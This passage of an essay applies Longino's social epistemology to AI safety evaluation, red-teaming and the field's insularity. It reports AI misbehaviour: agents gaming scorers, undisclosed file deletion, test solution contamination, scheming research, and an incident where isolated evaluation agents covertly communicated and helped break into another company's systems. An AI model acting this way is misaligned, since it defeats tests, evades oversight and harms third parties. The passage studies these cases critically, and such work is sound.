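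The twelfth report is the clearest case of transformative criticism, because it changed a method and, through it, a belief about the whole system. The ten reports that led to patches improved the product, but each changed little more than the company's belief about one prompt. They would be more transformative if someone asked why the same fault kept appearing and the company revised its general view of the model. The eleventh report changed nothing, but the company still treated it properly, provided that the tester could see the reasons and reply to them. The company could truthfully advertise that it had acted on 11 of 12 reports, but that figure would obscure the difference between the patches and the new definition.

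### Disagreement among testers

The reports in this example reached the company intact, but a critical judgement can also be lost earlier, when an organisation combines several testers' views. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call this problem "perspectival homogenization". It occurs when part of the process of designing, evaluating or aligning an AI system excludes relevant disagreement or reduces its influence. They draw on feminist philosophers whose view of objectivity is like Longino's, and say their argument applies to red-teaming, among other tasks.

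Majority voting is the simplest example. Suppose four testers judge whether an answer is safe, and one of them knows of a public dataset that someone could combine with the answer to identify a private person. The other three do not know this and call the answer safe. A vote discards the only informed judgement, and anyone who reads the result will think that the testers agreed. The dissenting tester is right, so disagreement can matter even when a question has a correct answer.

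Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking testers for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and giving them some way to respond to one another. They support recording each person's judgement, along with how the organisation chose the testers and the conditions they worked under. Documentation should also cover how these decisions fit together, since a careful record of disagreement is of little use if nobody with the relevant knowledge took part. Fazelpour and Fleisher admit that discussion takes time and can cause friction. But testers do not all have to talk to one another, and an organisation can arrange contact where disagreement is likely to be most useful.

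A record of this kind would help with two of Longino's conditions by giving outside critics something specific to challenge and showing readers how confident they should be. The report "Three of four testers found this safe, and the fourth gave the following reason" would correctly lead readers to a weaker conclusion than "safe" would.

### A public tracker of cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is much more open than the red teams in the interviews. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs new models on them and publishes every result. One test measures the share of runs in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

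*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

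Because this definition is public, outsiders can argue with it. Some might call the deletion careless and keep the word "cheating" for attempts to fool the scorer. If an agent cheated in 10% of runs and four in ten of those cases were like the deleted file, the narrower definition would lower the rate to 6%. It might also change the order of the models, if some mostly tampered with scores and others mostly crossed boundaries. But a company considering an agent has good reason to care about deleted files, whatever the agent was trying to do.

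Other evaluators define cheating differently. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a kind of cheating called solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that the test's designers did not mean it to have. It warns that its figures show what its current detection tool finds and are not absolute claims about any model. Even with an agreed definition, the cheating rate depends on whether the evaluator divides by passes or by all attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so passes obtained by cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. Both figures are correct, but neither is directly comparable with Gray Swan's rates.

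Outsiders have a harder time contesting how Gray Swan applies its definition, because the company keeps its test items private. It has a good reason, which is to keep the items out of the data on which developers train new models, but critics then cannot go through the tasks and decide for themselves whether an agent cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead releases all his computer tasks and records of what the agents did. He places known opportunities to cheat inside the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Anyone can check his verdicts, though developers can also train on his tasks. As a compromise, Gray Swan could let a few independent reviewers see the private items, or publish them once it has replaced them.

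Critics can also question what the rates mean. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. This view depends on the background assumption that agents behave similarly whether the stakes are low or high, which Gray Swan's rates for ordinary tasks cannot establish by themselves.

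The tracker does better on venues, since Gray Swan invites people to report errors and keeps a public list of changes. It is too new to judge its uptake of criticism. The entry for 2 December lists new results, a credit to Meta and updated charts, none of which is clearly a response to criticism. Better evidence of uptake would be an entry recording that an outsider had objected to a definition or a verdict, what Gray Swan decided and why, and which scores changed as a result.

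## Diversity, dissent and pluralism in AI safety

Gray Swan invites anyone to report errors in its tracker, but this helps little if everyone who responds thinks alike. Longino's fourth condition, tempered equality of intellectual authority, addresses this problem by requiring a community to seek out the relevant perspectives it lacks, and not to use power to exclude any. The equality is "tempered" because people differ in expertise. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, notes that Longino does not want every voice to count equally on every question, though she only sketches how a community should weigh them.

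Suppose a company tests a chatbot that gives advice about medicines. A nurse may know better than the engineers which wrong answers patients would act on, and an engineer may know better why the model gives those answers. Under tempered equality, each can be given more weight on the question they know better, but the company must not ignore the nurse because she can't program, or settle a dispute about the test in favour of whoever pays for it.

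### Viewpoints and social positions

A community can be diverse because its members think differently or because they come from different social groups. Standpoint theorists, who hold that members of oppressed groups can sometimes see what others miss, put more weight on social position. In *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?*, Conti Lorenzo (2020) describes Intemann's version of this view, which especially values "insider-outsiders", people from historically excluded groups who know a field well enough to criticise it. Longino wants diversity of points of view, which on Conti Lorenzo's reading includes social position but does not rank it above values and interests.

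The two kinds of diversity are often connected. Conti Lorenzo recounts how male researchers classified sexual behaviour between female primates as greeting or social bonding, because they assumed that sex took place only between a male and a female. They therefore thought that female primates had no orgasms. The mistake was discovered when women began doing their own research. Conti Lorenzo infers that a more diverse community is more likely to notice false assumptions, not that women make fewer of them. But the members of a safety team could come from ten different countries and still all have computer science degrees and the same idea of what counts as harm.

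### One correct account or several

Longino also wants communities to develop rival theories. Monists hold that every natural process has exactly one correct account and that all correct accounts fit together, while pluralists deny this. Longino thinks philosophers cannot settle the dispute in advance, and argues that scientists should pursue multiple approaches whichever side is right.

If pluralism is true, a new approach may reveal something that the existing one cannot, no matter how good the evidence for the existing one is. If monism is true, only one theory can be right, but scientists still have to compare rival theories to find out which. Longino says that they have no reason to believe a theory until they have tested it against all possible alternatives. This standard is too strict, since nobody could list every alternative, but a weaker claim is enough for her argument. A theory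 that has done better than three serious rivals deserves more confidence than one that has never been compared with any. She accepts that new approaches take time and money, and says that two or three may be enough.

Longino's main example is the study of human behaviour, to which she later devoted a book, *Studying Human Behavior* (reviewed by Potochnik). Behaviour geneticists look for correlations between the behaviour of relatives, or between genes and behaviour. Social-environmental researchers look for causes in families and other surroundings. Each side accuses the other of being political. The environmental researchers say the geneticists prop up racism and sexism, and the geneticists say the environmental researchers want dangerous social engineering. Longino thinks these caricatures probably misstate the values involved. In her view, the two approaches divide up the possible causes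 so differently that it makes no sense to ask which fits the data better, and each can find regularities that the other can't.

For example, suppose one team studies aggression in children who grew up in very similar homes, and another studies it in identical twins raised apart in very different homes. Genes will probably explain much of the variation among the children in the first study, but they cannot explain the differences between twins in the second. The first team may report that genes matter most and the second that homes do, and each could be right about the children it studied.

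Kitcher accepts pluralism of this kind. He compares theories to maps drawn with different projections, which can all be accurate because each matches the world only in certain respects. But he does not understand what Longino means when she adds that correct accounts may be impossible to reconcile. In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Longino reviewed a book of Kitcher's and found his pluralism too weak. Kitcher's *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002) quotes her description of a "more radical" pluralism, in which the sciences give inconsistent accounts of the same phenomena. He agrees that scientists often work with inconsistent theories. Bohr's model of the atom, for instance, contradicted classical electromagnetic theory. But scientists usually treat such a conflict as a reason for more research, and Kitcher holds that accounts that really conform to nature are consistent with one another.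 He asks Longino for a clear counterexample.

In her 2004 chapter, Longino offers the behaviour research as an example and asks why, if two incompatible models both work, we should not accept that both identify real causes. The research does not seem to be the counterexample Kitcher wanted, because the studies of children and twins do not contradict each other once each team says whom it studied. But consistent accounts can still be impossible to merge, and her advice to multiply approaches requires no more than that.

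Kitcher's other criticism is more useful for AI safety. He argues that Longino fails to separate two problems that greater inclusion might solve. In the "Millian Problem", researchers miss a correct hypothesis because the people likely to think of it are absent. In the "Interest Problem", researchers' findings are correct but serve only some people's needs, as when medical research neglects infectious diseases that mainly kill people in poor countries. A field can reduce the Millian Problem by recruiting researchers with different points of view, but to reduce the Interest Problem it has to change how institutions allocate money.

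### A close-knit field

AI safety developed largely outside universities. Web forums, career programmes, forecasting projects and prize competitions helped to hold the field together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Until recently, most academics considered the field fringe. Much of the funding for its non-profits comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. One such donor, Coefficient Giving, put more than $205 million into work on "transformative AI" between January 2024 and the article's publication. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

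The article's complaint is close to the Millian Problem, though it does not apply Longino's conditions. Funders, company researchers and the people who evaluate the companies' models are often friends, former colleagues or partners, and many live in the same few cities, so a few ideas can dominate. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain AI models by their inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream conferences and so reinvented existing methods.

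Transformer also quotes *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), in which Christopher Summerfield and colleagues examine research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers do not want. They compare it with attempts to teach language to apes in the 1970s. In one project, the psychologist Herbert Terrace first thought his chimpanzee Nim was making sentences, but videotapes showed Nim was often copying his teachers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming and belongs to a community that expects very powerful AI soon. People worried about rogue AI may see it too readily. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously and want better evidence.

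This is a good reason to check the results but not to reject them, since worried people can also be right. There is now also evidence from outside such experiments. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information about the evaluation. Something clearly went wrong, and that conclusion does not depend on over-interpreting an ambiguous answer. The agents' aims are still a matter of interpretation, however, and the field would benefit from having critics who do not already expect scheming examine them.

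Safety researchers have good reasons to work closely together. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who know one another can share information quickly and spend less time vetting collaborators. The forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues. Peer review in computer science is also in poor condition, and some overworked reviewers delegate the work to ChatGPT.

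These are strong arguments for keeping the forums, but weaker evidence that the right people take part. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor, wrote in 2023 that one reason safety researchers gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. On Longino's account, this is a reason to publish more widely, since close colleagues may share the same assumptions.

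Universities are not a complete remedy, since academics who dismissed alignment research for years were also ignoring relevant critics. A cheaper remedy would be to keep the fast discussions and pay a few sceptical outsiders to examine the most influential results afterwards. Public funding of the kind Dung proposes would help, because researchers who depend on one funder have a reason not to question its priorities.

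### Several goals for AI research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) are concerned with both of Kitcher's problems, though not in his terms. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) often means AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they do not. OpenAI's public definition refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft instead set a threshold of $100 billion in profits, according to press reports from December 2024. A system that helped many people who could pay very little might do badly by either definition.

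They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals in several ways, and give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them. They suggest, for example, dividing computing resources more evenly among different approaches, since few researchers outside large companies can afford to train the most advanced systems. They accept that a single goal may sometimes be necessary, as in a collective response to climate change, but do not think a research field should start by assuming that it is.

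Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that efforts to define AGI better, such as a proposal by Morris and colleagues that separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, may solve some of the problems. But they think many people like AGI as a goal because it gives the field one unifying vision, which a better definition would leave in place. Their argument seems right about where to spend research money. It has less bearing on what safety researchers should study, because companies are trying to build AGI and someone has to examine the results, whether or not the goal is a good one.

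Having several goals is also different from having several correct accounts, since a monist could fund research on both medical AI and translation. A single decision is harder when different approaches support different choices, as may happen in Longino's example of nuclear waste storage. For such cases she suggests starting from a 1953 paper by Richard Rudner, which gives an early version of the inductive-risk argument that Johnson applies to recidivism algorithms.

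Rudner's idea can show when a disagreement matters. Suppose one evaluation method puts the chance that a new AI model will cause a serious accident at 1%, and another puts it at 6%. Releasing the model would bring 10 units of benefit. If an accident would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 1 or 6 units, and the benefit is greater on either estimate. If an accident would do 500 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 or 30 units, and the benefit is greater only on the first estimate. In the second case, a panel that heard only from people who use the first method would not know that the decision was difficult.

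### Harmful and insincere critics

Longino holds that a community must cultivate dissenters, not just tolerate them. Hicks (2023) describes a difficulty that Natalia Baeza raised in a graduate seminar. Racist and sexist scientists also disagree with the mainstream, so Longino seems to require communities to cultivate them too. Intemann has similarly asked whether astronomers need members of the Flat Earth Society, or whether cancer researchers need the views of tobacco companies.

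Conti Lorenzo argues that a community should admit people with harmful views and rely on Longino's conditions to defeat those views. Believers in a flat Earth refuse to change their minds in response to criticism, so they fail the uptake condition. Tobacco companies owe their influence to money, which does not count as a source of authority under tempered equality. Conti Lorenzo prefers this approach to a ban because harmful views are not always easy to identify. She also thinks that if feminists gave their own values a privileged place in science, they could no longer object to men's bias simply on the grounds that it is bias.

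Longino's account works fairly well against people who manufacture doubt. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, quotes a passage in which Longino says that critics, too, must take account of the replies they receive. An AI company that disputes evidence that its product is dangerous should get a hearing, since it may have the best data. But the other side can ask the company to publish that data, and once the other side has answered the objection, the company can't demand another delay by repeating it.

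Answering objections takes time, and people outside science may suffer in the meantime. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, discusses the South African president Thabo Mbeki, who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS and drew attention to a few scientists who denied it. Mainstream scientists feared disastrous consequences for treatment. Longino's conditions could require researchers to listen to such dissenters, but they do not require a government to delay treatment until the dispute is settled.

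Hicks does not think the uptake condition solves the problem of racist science. Drawing on Aaron Panofsky's history of behaviour genetics, Hicks says that researchers in the field engaged with some technical criticism, adopted new genetic methods, and at least nominally gave up the strongest claims about heredity, but deflected criticism of how racists used their work. Those who study race and intelligence can therefore claim, with some plausibility, to be responsive to criticism. Hicks also thinks that responsiveness is beside the point, because racist views are odious even when the people who hold them are open-minded, and that this is sufficient reason to marginalise them.

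The philosopher Kristina Rolin argues that tempered equality already excludes racist ideologies, because they deny people intellectual authority on the basis of who they are. Hicks objects that this would also exclude standpoint theorists, since they treat people in some social positions as better placed to know things than others. The objection seems hasty, because a standpoint theorist can say, without denying anybody a hearing, that experience of poverty helps someone understand it, much as one can say that a nurse knows more about patients.

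Hicks is nevertheless right that the main objection to racism is moral. Longino can accept this, because she includes ethical guidelines among a community's public standards. A research community could require members to treat one another as equals, and enforce this rule even against someone who answers every technical criticism. If critics called the rule too broad, the community would have to defend it. Excluding people for how they treat colleagues is easier to defend than excluding a hypothesis, because an unwelcome hypothesis can still be true.

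### AI systems as critics

AI systems might take the place of the right critics when those critics are missing or too slow, since AI systems can read a paper in seconds and do not depend on a grantmaker's goodwill. But a critic is most useful when it thinks of something others have missed, and Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that models tend to give the same few answers. The paper cites Longino for the idea that diverse communities can expose blind spots.

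Kirsten and colleagues measured models' coverage, the share of valid answers to a question that a model gives. They tested ten models on two kinds of task, writing about a well-known member of a given profession and proving a mathematical theorem. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in ten attempts the models shown in one comparison gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of those on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein most often. Together, the models covered only 2% to 24% of the list for each profession.

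In ten ordinary attempts, the models gave on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, but they gave many more when Kirsten and colleagues asked for several at once or kept asking for new ones. But 22% of the repeated requests produced no valid new name, and 71% of the names from one model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

Naming physicists differs from criticising research, Euclid's proof is a sensible default, and Wikipedia's lists are incomplete. Still, the results suggest that someone who asks a model once what is wrong with a safety test will probably get a standard objection. It would be better to ask for several objections, rule out those already given, and have a person discard the bad ones.

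Törnberg, who also draws on Longino, argues that AI agents with the same underlying model or training data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in safety tests. If five such reviewers make their mistakes independently, the probability that all five miss a given flaw is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all miss the same flaws, the probability is still 30%. If the shared blind spots cover only 10% of flaws and the other misses are independent, the five will overlook about 10%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spots will not bring the figure below that.

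Törnberg therefore recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see the others'. Kirsten and colleagues found that different models favoured different answers, which gives some support for mixing models.

Reviewers eventually have to communicate, and what they tell one another can affect their conclusions. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a community choosing between the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that it takes in oxygen. Eight agents observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, and eight observed how its mass changed. When the agents shared only what each theory predicted, those who observed the gas favoured phlogiston and those who observed the mass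 favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that AI systems that help with science should be able to hold several theories at once and communicate how strongly they support each. But in their simulation, the agents started with the better theory among their options, and one group had good evidence for it. If the most confident agents had been wrong, sharing their confidence could have spread the error, which is why Törnberg wants independent judgements first.

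AI models used as critics are more promising for Kitcher's Millian Problem than for his Interest Problem. A model may well suggest an objection that a nurse would have raised about the medical chatbot, and engineers can check whether the objection is correct. But a model can only predict which mistakes nurses and patients would want the company to fix first, so the company would still have to ask them.
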